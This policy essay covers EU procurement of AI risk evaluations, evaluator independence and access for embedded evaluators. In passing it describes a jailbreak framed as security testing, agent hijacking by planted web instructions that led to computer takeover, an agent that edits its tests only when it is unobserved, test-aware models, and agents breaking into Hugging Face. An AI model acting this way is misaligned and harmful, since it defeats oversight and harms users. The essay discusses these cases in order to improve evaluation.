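The threshold also depends heavily on the scenario. If the criminal could try 1,000 clinics, the same reasoning would give a threshold of 0.2%, and the contractor would need about 1,500 attempts. This is why the workshops matter so much. A mistaken assumption about how criminals work can make a careful test useless, and a scenario that nobody at the workshops thinks of may not be tested.

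Under the tender, the contractor develops new tests that stay private to the Commission, and it also fits existing public tests into the risk model. For example, a public collection of hacking puzzles might cover the break-in but not the search for patient records across a clinic's network. Once the contractor has matched each puzzle to a step in the scenario, it knows which private tests it still has to build. Without this matching, the AI Office could receive many scores without a clear idea of which danger each one measures.

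The contract also needs a reference procedure and a reporting template. The procedure might fix the number of attempts, the computing budget and the scoring rules. The template would record those choices, along with the model version, its scaffold and any active protections. Suppose the agent breaks into 4 of 150 imitation clinics. That rate, 2.7%, is above the threshold, but the statistical uncertainty range is roughly 1% to 7%. An honest evaluator would report the range and state that the test did not settle whether the agent had crossed the threshold. An official who saw only "2.7%, threshold exceeded" would think the evidence was stronger than it is.

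Under the notice, thresholds inform later work on evaluations, and crossing one has no automatic legal effect. This seems sensible for a borderline result like 4 in 150. But the AI Office then has to decide what to do about each result, and a company could press the office to treat a bad one as inconclusive.

The AI Office can also order more complex evaluations on demand, including red-teaming and uplift studies. In red-teaming, skilled people try any method they can think of to get a system to do harm. A red team might discover that the agent refuses to attack a clinic but will do so if the user claims to be testing the clinic's security. Such a finding would show that a weakness exists, but not how often ordinary criminals would find it.

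An uplift study comes closer to the original scenario because it tests people. The contractor could recruit computing students with no hacking experience, give half of them the agent and the other half only ordinary software and the internet, and compare how many in each group get into an imitation clinic. The study would need about 100 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 25%. If each student cost €1,000 in pay, supervision and computing, the study would cost €200,000, a tenth of Lot 2's three-year budget. The Commission therefore can't order many such studies.

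The contractors also regularly brief the AI Office on new models, sources of risk, elicitation techniques, protections and incidents. These briefings could keep the rest of the work from going out of date. If someone publishes a scaffold that doubles agents' success rate in hacking tests, the clinic result from six months earlier may be far too low, and a briefing would give the AI Office a reason to order another test. It could order that test as on-demand work, without a new tender. Without this option, the Commission would be committed until the end of 2028 to the work it could foresee in 2025.

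### The interface for testing agents

Lot 6 covers software, cloud infrastructure support and a method for evaluating models on many kinds of benchmark, with a focus on complex tasks for agents. SamuelK describes it as a system for testing how models make decisions and interact with environments such as web browsers and operating systems. The notice calls this an "agentic evaluation interface", and in practice it would contain or connect to a test harness.

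It applies across the other lots because several of them need the same equipment. The clinic test and the test in which an agent finds a forbidden password both need imitation computers, a scaffold, a record of every command and a way to reset the network after each attempt, although the first measures hacking skill and the second a tendency to break rules. If the contractors for Lots 2 and 3 each built their own equipment, they would duplicate much of the cost. They might also give the same model different scaffolds, and then nobody could tell whether it did worse in one test because of the task or the scaffold.

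A shared interface also makes it easier to add models. Suppose the AI Office wants to run five sets of tests on ten models. Without a shared interface, someone may have to write 50 connections, one for each pair. With one, each model and each set of tests connects once, for a total of 15. Adding an eleventh model then takes one more connection instead of five. This could save weeks when a company has just released a model and officials want a quick answer.

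In Lot 6, the cloud support and the method matter as much as the software. Agents can run for hours, so an evaluator may need many imitation networks at once to finish 150 attempts in a reasonable time. The method has to set rules such as how much computing an agent may use and whether it gets partial credit for completing three steps out of four. If these rules differed between risk lots, the results would not be comparable even if every lot used the same software.

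The drawback is that a mistake in the interface can affect every lot that uses it. If its scaffold often loses track of long tasks, agents will look less dangerous in tests of hacking, manipulation and loss of control. Officials might be reassured by five low scores without realising that the same flaw lowered them all. The contractor can reduce this risk by letting evaluators swap in another scaffold, and the AI Office could occasionally repeat a test on separate software.

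Lot 6 has the smallest budget in SamuelK's split, at €360,000 a year if it lasts three years. The contractor could save money by building on free software such as UK AISI's Inspect. The schedule may be a bigger problem, because the contractors already announced for the risk lots started work around the beginning of 2026 and need to know early what format their tests should take. If the interface arrives a year later, they will have to wait or build temporary tools and convert their tests afterwards.

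### Secret and published tests

The Commission is paying for new tests that only it may use, while also adopting published ones. There are strong reasons to keep tests secret. Models may learn published answers in training, and a developer can practise on a published test until the score improves, even if the underlying danger has barely changed. Some biological and chemical tests are also dangerous to publish, because a list of difficult problems with correct answers could help the people evaluators worry about.

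But secrecy makes it harder to find mistakes. If a bug makes an imitation clinic's records impossible to reach, every agent will fail and the model will look safe. Outside researchers often find such errors when they can read a test, but only a few people see a private one. A company that receives a bad result also can't check whether the test was fair if it has never seen it. Published tests let companies measure their own models before release and let other governments repeat the work.

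A private test also becomes less private each time an evaluator uses it. If the AI Office sends questions to a model running on the company's own computers, the company could record them. It may promise not to keep them or train on them, but the Commission can't easily verify this. The same applies to an agent's tasks, because the scaffold sends the model a description of each one. Test writers can also take their knowledge of the test to their next client, even when the contract forbids them to reuse the questions.

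The best arrangement is probably for the contractor to publish the risk model, the method and a few sample tasks, so that outsiders can criticise the approach, and to keep most of the tasks private. Reviewers outside the contractor's team can check the private set under a duty of confidentiality. The AI Office can test each model on just part of the private set and retire tasks as they become known. For agents, the contractor can also change the details of a task each time, such as the layout of the clinic's network, so that a memorised solution no longer works.

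Running both public and private tests on the same model can help show whether the model or its developer has seen the public questions. Suppose humans find the two sets equally hard, but a model scores 80% on the public set and 55% on the private one. The most likely explanation is prior exposure to the public questions. The contractor needs human scores on both sets to rule out the possibility that the private set is simply harder, which is another reason to pay for human baselines.

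The right balance depends on the dangers each lot covers. Secrecy makes most sense for Lot 1, where the tests themselves could help an attacker. The case for it is weaker for much of Lot 5. Publishing a test for discrimination in hiring wouldn't help an attacker, and people who may face that discrimination have a good claim to see how the Commission measures it. Companies could still train their models to pass, so the contractor might publish the test's design but withhold some of the job applications used in it.

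### What the lots leave thin

The tender assigns risks to separate lots, but a single attack can combine them. In the clinic scenario, the agent might get in by sending the receptionist a convincing message that asks for a password. This uses manipulation to carry out a cyberattack, so it falls under both Lot 2 and Lot 4. The two contractors could each leave it to the other, or each test only half of it. An agent that is mediocre at hacking but good at deception could then get acceptable results in both sets of tests and still break into the clinic. The AI Office is the only party that sees every lot, so it will have to look for such combinations and order tests of them.

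Interactions among many agents get even less attention. Every risk lot concerns dangers from models, and the notice's short description does not mention groups of agents. The phrase "agentic interaction" in Lot 6 could include agents interacting with one another, but SamuelK's summary mentions only browsers and operating systems. Two agents that behave well on their own can still cause trouble together. For example, a shop's pricing agent might raise its price whenever a rival's agent does, until customers pay far more without either company having planned it. An agent may also treat a message from another agent as an instruction, so that one hijacked agent misleads the rest.

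These dangers are hard to test because agents can be combined in so many ways. Ten different agents form 45 possible pairs, and 100 form 4,950. Larger groups and different scaffolds add more combinations. A contractor could start with a few common situations, such as a market or a shared office system, and compare what agents do alone with what they do together. The on-demand part of the contracts may be broad enough to pay for this. The Lot 6 contractor could help at little extra cost by designing the interface from the start to run several agents in one environment.

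The lots also barely cover agents already in use. The European Commission considers agents subject to the AI Act's rules for AI systems as well as its rules for general-purpose models. The rules for AI systems include the ban on harmful manipulation, and makers of agents may need to build in safeguards to comply with it. But the tender is for help with the rules for models. A laboratory test can show what a model does with the evaluator's scaffold, but a clinic's booking agent may have different tools, access to real records and instructions that its software supplier recently changed.

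The AI Office should learn of some of this from the regular briefings, which include incidents, but usually only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. To find problems earlier, the Commission would need records of what deployed agents do, or permission to test them where they are used. It could also have a contractor buy popular agents and test them as sold, as the Joint Research Centre does with vehicles. This would be cheap and wouldn't need any developer's permission, but it would miss agents that companies build for their own use.

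## Choosing evaluators: skill and independence

Even with a good contract, a government needs an evaluator with the skill to find dangers and the independence to report them. It is hard to get both because many of the people who can test advanced AI learned how at the companies that build it, or still work with those companies.

### When a company has to bring in an outside evaluator

A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice needs independent outside evaluators for its model unless one of two exceptions applies.

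A company can go without an outside evaluator if the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that already counts as safe under the Code. It has to show this separately for each risk, so it might need an outside evaluator for cyberattacks but not for chemical weapons. The comparison relies partly on quick benchmarks, which can be a poor guide to how models perform as agents. If the old model gets each step of a task right 98% of the time and the new one 99%, a quick benchmark could easily miss the difference. But on a 50-step task with no retries, the old model would succeed about 36% of the time and the new one about 60%. The company must also be unaware of any other difference that could raise the risk, so the AI Office could ask what it knew about the new model's performance as an agent.

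The other exception is for a company that looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The Code says the company must start looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days. If nobody suitable comes forward, the company must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The think tank interface had argued for a stricter rule that would exempt a company only if a four-week search found no qualified evaluator. It thought a firm rule would give new evaluation organisations the certainty they need to enter the market.

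This exception is easy to abuse if each company decides who is qualified. A company could require ten years' experience of testing AI agents, which almost nobody has, and then report that its search had failed. The AI Office needs its own standard for who is qualified so that it can tell whether a company made a genuine search.

### The AI Office's scoring proposal

The AI Office presented a draft of such a standard at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. Experts from 19 of the 20 organisations it had selected took part. The European Commission had called for participants with experience of high-quality evaluations, such as red-teaming and uplift studies, or a strong record of work on AI governance. The Office published a report of the workshop on 21 October, with a summary on the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*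 page.

The Office wants to develop a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and to make at least parts of it public. A qualified evaluator should have expertise in the subject of the risk and the skills to run an evaluation. An evaluator with only one of these can make mistakes. A virologist may know which laboratory steps are hard but fail to notice that a poor scaffold limited the agent's performance. A software engineer might fix the scaffold but then set problems that any biology student could solve.

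According to the European Commission, an independent evaluator is free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. For example, a provider could have managerial influence by holding a seat on the evaluator's board, financial influence by supplying most of the evaluator's income, or operational influence by deciding which tests the evaluator can run.

Participants generally liked the proposal but had questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The Office replied at the workshop and in the written report. It says the report reflects its current views, which may change as the field develops, so the criteria aren't settled.

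The participants had an interest in the outcome, because many organisations that know enough to advise on the criteria will also want to score well on them. The Office could hardly have avoided this, but it could balance their advice by consulting people who don't sell evaluations, such as financial auditing specialists.

A lot will depend on how the Office combines the scores. If it averages them, an evaluator with 9 out of 10 for skill and 3 for independence will rank equal to one with 6 for both, and a company that wants a gentle report would have a good reason to choose the first. A minimum score for each criterion would prevent this, because outstanding skill could no longer make up for a close tie to the company.

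The Office could also test skill directly instead of relying on CVs and past publications. It could give candidates a model that its engineers had secretly trained to underperform on hacking tasks, and see which candidates noticed. This would cost more than reading applications, but it would let new organisations without famous clients prove their skill.

Experts the European Commission appoints under Article 92 of the AI Act fall outside this system. They must meet the criteria in Article 68(2), which include independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, covers their selection. Contractors who bid in a tender come under the EU's spending rules instead.

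### Dependence on AI companies

An evaluator may need an AI company's money, its permission to use a model, or the goodwill of a possible future employer.

An AI evaluator that also sells consulting or software to a developer could lose that business by asking awkward questions. Financial auditors have faced a similar conflict of interest. In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year, after years of accounts that had hidden large debts. Nobody can say exactly how much the fees affected Andersen's judgement, but challenging Enron's accounts would have put the other work at risk as well as the audit.

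The need for access to models can weaken an evaluator's independence even if it takes no money from developers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) draws on earlier research to show that developers decide who may use their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe those models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Even without threats, an evaluator that specialises in testing a few leading models can feel pressure because it knows it will have to ask the same companies for access again.

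Companies can also influence what the public learns. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. Anthropic later agreed that it could not veto the findings of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, although it can demand narrowly defined redactions. But SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

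SecureBio is also helping to write the Commission's tests for biological threats. The Commission should know the terms of its work with Anthropic, because an organisation that hopes for better terms has a reason to keep the company happy. Nothing here suggests that SecureBio would soften a result, and its experience with Anthropic may well improve its tests.

A company can influence an evaluation by choosing who conducts it. In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations that would assess its models and safeguards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the team and choose which of its own employees they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer. Some vetting is reasonable when outsiders will see confidential systems. But a company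 that can reject researchers without giving a reason can influence the report without editing it, by keeping out its sharpest critics.

Job offers are perhaps the hardest tie to see. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes an assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The evaluators correctly answered "No" on a standard checklist because it asked only whether anyone worked for the company at the time. The paper also describes a former OpenAI employee who joined METR and was credited in a report evaluating OpenAI, although the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. Neither case shows that a finding changed, but both show that a question about current employment misses recent and prospective jobs. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

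### Dependence on the public buyer

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies may come to rely on a government instead. If most of its income comes from one agency, it has a reason to please that agency to get its contract renewed. A regulator that has opened an investigation may hope for a result that justifies it, while a government that wants AI companies to invest may prefer a result that shows few problems. In Britain, a company's displeasure could also affect a contractor through UK AISI, which depends on the companies' consent.

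Control over publication gives the buyer more power. The Commission's test sets are meant only for the Commission, so the people who wrote them can't defend them in public if an official misreads a score. If the agency shelves an alarming report, the contract may prevent the evaluator from telling anyone.

The same problem arises in a dispute about the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that such a body needs independence from states as well as from industry. They compare it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summary for policymakers governments must approve line by line. Such approval can make officials more willing to accept a document, but readers then can't tell which sentences come from scientists and which from negotiators.

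A public buyer can use the contract to limit its influence over an evaluator. It can let the evaluator publish its method and a statement of its main conclusion after a fixed delay, with only dangerous or confidential details removed. It can also require officials to comment on drafts in writing, so that a later reviewer can see what changes they requested. A framework with several suppliers also helps, provided the buyer doesn't quietly stop placing orders with a supplier that reports unfavorable results.

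### Shared donors

Many evaluators rely on charitable money, which seems to solve both problems, but the donors may have their own ties to the AI industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the connections between AI companies, charities and members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. It finds that wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that these charities support evaluators, and that staff move between all three.

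Bak-Coleman's map shows connections, but not whether any of them changed a result. As he expects his critics to point out, some of these donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. A donor who worries about AI may also want evaluators to be tough. His main point is about trust, and he asks how people would feel if investors in oil companies funded the charities that support the oil industry's inspectors.

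A common donor causes another problem, even if the donor owns no shares. Suppose a regulator asks two evaluators to check a model and both find it safe. If one foundation supports both, their opinions may not be independent, because they may have hired similar people, chosen the same dangers to study, and so missed the same thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people. Donors interested mainly in catastrophes may pay for many tests for biological weapons risks and very few for discrimination in hiring.

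Publishing donors' names is a start, but Tucker and colleagues rightly say that this isn't the same as managing their influence. A buyer also needs to know how much each donor gave, whether the money came with conditions, and whether the donor has a large stake in the company being tested. It could then pair evaluators that have different backers for its most important tests.

### The evaluators' own standards

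The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, first published in December 2025, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Among other things, the provider must have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose possible conflicts of interest. METR, SecureBio and the research non-profit Transluce were early users.

The AI Evaluator Forum went further in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of 18 September 2026 on embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. Under the letter's conditions, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on what it finds. Evaluators should keep full editorial control. The letter also calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues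 after an unflattering report. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including people from FAR.AI, SecureBio, SaferAI and GovAI, four of the six organisations in the European Commission's consortium on chemical and biological risks. The Commission has since sought expert advice on embedded evaluation too.

The ban on other business is probably the most useful of these conditions, since it would prevent an arrangement like Enron's. It is also the most open to dispute, because the letter does not define "significant". Few people would object to SecureBio working as an embedded evaluator if it earned 2% of its income from licensing its tests to AI companies, but many would if it earned 50%.

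Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 is full of loopholes. He objects that its question about employment is too narrow and that it doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a research company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let the assessment continue. A rival that invests in an evaluator might gain from a harsh report, which is the opposite of the incentive people usually worry about.

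He compares AEF-1 with the rules that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use for their medical guidelines. Under those rules, a tie to a company counts as relevant if the company makes a competing product. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

These criticisms are mostly convincing, but the standard is still better than none. An evaluator that fills in the checklist leaves a record that others can check, and the Forum can easily add questions about past jobs, pending offers and competitors. METR's own policy has a broader test that would cover most of these cases. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment.

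### An evaluator that earns 40% of its income from one developer

The Commission has to follow the EU's Financial Regulation (2024/2509) when it buys an evaluation. Before awarding a contract, it must check that the winning bidder has no "professional conflicting interests" that could harm its performance. These interests arise when a firm's past or current work affects, or risks affecting, its capacity to perform a contract independently, impartially and objectively. A separate rule covers conflicts of interest among officials, such as when the person scoring the bids is married to a bidder.

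Suppose a small firm has an income of €5 million a year, and €2 million of that, or 40%, comes from testing one developer's models before release. The firm then bids for a €300,000 contract to test the same developer's newest agent for the AI Office. Its team is excellent and already knows how the developer's models behave. But if its report leads the Commission to restrict the agent, the developer could end a relationship worth €2 million a year to the firm, almost seven times the value of the contract.

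The Financial Regulation sets no percentage at which an interest becomes disqualifying, so the Commission would have to look at the facts. It has several possible remedies.

The Commission could reject the bid, which would affect only this contract and would not be a punishment. The regulation also allows the Commission to bar firms from EU contracts for serious misconduct, but having a large client isn't misconduct. Rejecting the bid removes the conflict of interest completely, and it is probably the right decision if another bidder can do the work nearly as well. If nobody else can, the Commission may end up with a test that misses the danger.

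The firm could declare the €2 million and go ahead. Disclosure is necessary in any case, because the Commission can't judge a tie it doesn't know about, but it is a weak remedy on its own. If a firm that earns 40% of its income from the developer reports that the agent succeeded in 1% of attempts, an official can't work out what the figure would have been without that tie. The official can only trust the report a little less or ask someone else to repeat the test.

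**Recusal.** The firm could keep employees who do work for the developer off the Commission's contract. This works well when only one person has a conflict of interest, such as an analyst who has applied for a job at the developer. Here the whole firm has one, because losing the developer's business might force it to dismiss staff from every team, and the director who signs the report would know this.

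**Splitting the work.** The Commission could use the firm's knowledge without letting it judge its own client. The firm might build the imitation computer networks and advise on scaffolds, while a second evaluator chooses the final tasks, runs them and writes the report. The firm could still help its client by building networks with the kinds of flaws that the client's agent usually misses, or by passing on details of the test. So the second evaluator would need to change some of the tasks, and the contract would have to forbid the firm from sharing any of them.

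Splitting the work seems best if this firm's skills are rare, and excluding the firm seems best if they are not. The same caution should apply if it bids to test an agent made by a rival of its largest client, because a report that kept the agent off the market could help that client.

The Commission also has to keep checking for conflicts of interest after it signs a contract. A contractor with no ties to developers in January may accept a large contract from one in June. The Commission's standard contracts therefore require contractors to report new conflicts and resolve them. When the Commission places an order under a framework contract, it can also pass over a firm that has a conflict.

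A rule based only on the percentage of income that comes from a developer would treat large and small organisations very differently. A non-profit with a budget of €500,000 that takes €200,000 from a developer would report 40%, while a consultancy with an income of €1 billion could take €20 million from the same developer and report only 2%. The consultancy's testing unit might still depend almost entirely on that developer, so the Commission should ask about the unit's income as well as the whole company's.

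### Strict rules and a small pool of experts

Supporters of strict independence can cite evidence from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that drug and medical device studies with company sponsorship reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than studies without it. The sponsored researchers may not have been dishonest, but they may have chosen a weak comparison or a convenient measure of success. An AI evaluator has just as many choices to make. For example, it could stop improving a scaffold after two days instead of ten, and the resulting low score would still look credible.

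The public also can't check most evaluations, because many of the tests and models are secret. People have to decide whether to trust the evaluator, and an obvious tie to the company is a good reason not to. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors the companies chose.

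However, very few organisations can do this work, and the same names recur in government contracts and companies' announcements. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, so demand is likely to grow. A rule that excluded anyone who had worked for an AI company in the past four years would remove many of the people who know how the newest agents work.

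Even skilled evaluators find agents difficult to evaluate. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site investigating. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three said he lacked good methods for understanding what many agents were doing together. A less experienced team would probably have understood less. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, says that results become more variable as testing moves from a single model to a group of agents.

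Strict independence rules can also backfire, because the Code exempts companies from outside evaluation if they can't find a qualified evaluator. If the AI Office's rules are so strict that only two organisations in Europe qualify to test for a certain risk, and both are busy, a company can honestly say that its search failed. The model may then reach the market with no outside evaluation.

The disagreement depends on whether an evaluator's extra skill outweighs the effect of its ties to the developer. Suppose a highly skilled evaluator with such ties would notice a dangerous model 90% of the time but play down the danger in a third of those cases. It would then report the danger 60% of the time. Suppose also that a less skilled evaluator with no ties would notice the danger only 60% of the time but always report it. The two would warn the regulator equally often. If the ties affected fewer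 reports, the skilled evaluator would be the better choice. Nobody has measured these rates for AI evaluations, which is one reason the dispute is hard to settle.

If the regulator hired both evaluators and their mistakes were unrelated, at least one would report the danger 84% of the time, a large improvement for the price of a second test. The two would be more likely to miss the same danger if the developer chose both or the same donor funded both, which is a reason to avoid either arrangement.

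If a firm that depends on a developer reports that the developer's agent is dangerous, the regulator should take this very seriously, since the firm had a strong incentive to say the opposite. A reassuring report from the same firm is much weaker evidence. A regulator short of evaluators could therefore accept firms with some ties to developers for early screening and save its most independent evaluators for models that pass screening but could do a lot of damage if the result was wrong.

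In the long run, the supply of independent evaluators depends on who pays them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An evaluator could then criticise one company without losing all its income. But if the companies also ran the fund, they could still favour evaluators that none of them found too troublesome. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports outside assessment only "in appropriate contexts", which leaves its members a lot of discretion.

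A public body could instead collect the money for evaluations and choose the evaluators, much as the European Central Bank charges banks a yearly fee to fund its supervision. interface wants the AI Office to accredit evaluators, and the Office's scoring system could become the basis for accreditation. This would at least let companies and public buyers find a qualified evaluator without starting a new search from scratch each time.

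Contracts can reduce the remaining risks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating evaluators, because people who work with the same company for years may become too comfortable with it. But each new team has to learn the company's systems, and because so few evaluators are available, the next one may have worked for the same company two years earlier.

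## Arranging access to the agent and keeping tests contained

A skilled, independent evaluator can still miss a danger if the developer shows it only part of the agent. The evaluator also has to stop the agent from doing harm during the test, which OpenAI failed to do in the Hugging Face attack. Better access can make containment harder, because some of the most informative tests use a model with its protections removed.

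### What each kind of access shows

AI companies and evaluators have no common scale of access. The EU's Code of Practice asks for "appropriate" access but does not specify what this means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They add that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their results less reliable. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, brought together about 40 experts to work on the problem. Its *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* describes access as fragmented and largely dependent on the companies. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on workshops with evaluators, security specialists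 and company staff to work towards a shared framework.

| Access to | What an evaluator can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | What a customer can get the agent to do, and whether its protections hold | What the model could do without them |
| The model with safeguards off | How capable the model is, if elicitation is good | How the product behaves with its protections on |
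| Reasoning traces | How the model arrived at an action, and whether it wrote that it was in a test | Anything the model did not write down |
| The developer's scaffold and tools | What the agent can do in the form that customers use | The effect of later changes |
| Logs of real use | Rare failures, and what people use the agent for | Harm that left no record |
| Models used only inside the company | Dangers that arise before release | What customers will do with the model later |

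OpenAI gave UK AISI several of these at once in 2025. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the institute tested protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and in GPT-5 before its release. It received versions of the models with some protections lifted, prototypes, and OpenAI's internal policies. Its testers filed more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing its policy enforcement, retraining models, and altering software.

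Reasoning traces are the text a model writes while it works out what to do. If a booking agent cancels the wrong patient's appointment, the trace may show whether it confused two names or decided to free a slot for someone else. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it in the trace, so Apollo Research wants evaluators to be able to use "steering", which means changing signals inside the model and watching how its behaviour changes. For example, they could try to weaken the signals linked to recognising a test and see whether the model then breaks more rules.

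Logs of an agent's real use can reveal rare failures that tests are likely to miss. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one task out of 10,000. An evaluator who runs 1,000 test tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, while the logs of a million real tasks would contain about 100 cases. Those logs also contain customers' private information, so the company may need to remove names or let evaluators search the logs on its own computers without taking copies.

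Examining only the finished model may also fail to reveal how it came to behave as it does. Apollo Research proposes that outsiders examine whole training runs, including checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), the training tasks and the rewards the model received. If a developer rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of checks, the agent may learn to edit the checks. By the end of training, it might do this only when it detects no sign of being watched. Earlier checkpoints could show when the behaviour began, and the developer's records could show how staff responded.

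### Why access to the model can miss what the agent does

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows why an evaluator needs access to the whole product. OpenAI explains in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) that CAISI had early access, which helped its team understand how the system fitted together, and then attacked the released version.

The team found two new security flaws but at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. The combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet.

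The danger arose because the software had flaws and the language model sometimes followed planted instructions. A test of the model alone could have revealed that it did this, but not that this could give someone control of a computer. Conventional security testers might have dismissed the software flaws as harmless, as CAISI did at first.

The agent's permissions matter just as much. Suppose two clinics use the same booking agent, but one lets it only read the diary and the other lets it email patients and change their records. Planted instructions could cause an embarrassing mistake at the first clinic and a serious leak at the second, though the model would get the same score in both. A public body should therefore ask for the agent's instructions, its list of tools, its permissions and the actions that need a person's approval. It should also ask the developer to report changes to any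 of these, since a new permission can mean an earlier test result is no longer valid.

### Access by voluntary agreement

CAISI and UK AISI had this access because OpenAI agreed to it. Voluntary access works well when both sides want the testing. OpenAI got skilled people to look for weaknesses in its product, and the institutes learned how a leading agent works. UK AISI and OpenAI met weekly, so the testers could ask for things as they found they needed them. A formal demand for access might have made the exchange slower and more guarded.

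But when access is voluntary, the company decides how much to give. It has more reason to welcome a search for flaws it can fix in a day than a test that might delay a product by six months. OpenAI itself also reported the successes above, and a company is unlikely to publicize access it refused. A public body that relies on consent could at least publish what access it requested and what it received. In the EU, the Commission can demand access if a company refuses.

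### Evaluators inside the company

An outside test usually looks at a model at one moment, often just before release. In an embedded evaluation, outsiders stay longer and can trace a strange result back to the training records and the engineers responsible. Leicht argues in *send them in* that governments need a permanent presence of this kind, because many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to set up training, long before there is a product to test. He imagines a few outsiders reading the company's internal messages, checking logs and asking to see executives.

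The AI Office is now considering how such work should be done. On 27 November 2026 it invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. The Office will use applicants' proposals to select participants and prepare a joint document for discussion. The European Commission lists questions in three areas.

It raises questions about what qualifications embedded evaluators need beyond the baseline for other outside evaluators, whether a regulator should grade them publicly, and how to count work they did under confidentiality agreements. The last question matters because an evaluator may be unable to show anyone its most relevant experience.

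The Commission asks about access to models used only inside the company, training data, logs of internal use, monitoring systems and records of incidents. It also raises the possibility of advance notice about new training methods, and asks how long evaluators should stay and who settles a dispute if they want to widen their investigation. A fixed scope is a weakness because evaluators may not know which records matter until they have read the first batch.

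The Commission's questions on publication cover an evaluator's right to describe its methods, its findings and the access it was refused, and a company's grounds for removing or delaying material. The Commission also asks whether a report should mark each removal and explain whether it affects the conclusions. Readers can still judge a finding if a server address is blacked out, but not if the company removes the number of times an agent broke a rule.

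The published proposals deal with different parts of the problem. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter concentrates on independence. GovAI's white paper recommends rotating evaluators, which is also on the Commission's list. The Commission cites Apollo Research's principles for embedded evaluation as a model for submissions, and Apollo's plan for examining training runs suggests what evaluators could do with the access. METR's October proposal goes further on access. Mother Jones reports that METR would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying the same questions.

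### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since September

Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to bring in embedded evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September.

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is in charge of the work. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. The Forum's letter advises against this kind of tie. But Accenture won't be the only check, because METR already has employee-level access and Anthropic is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

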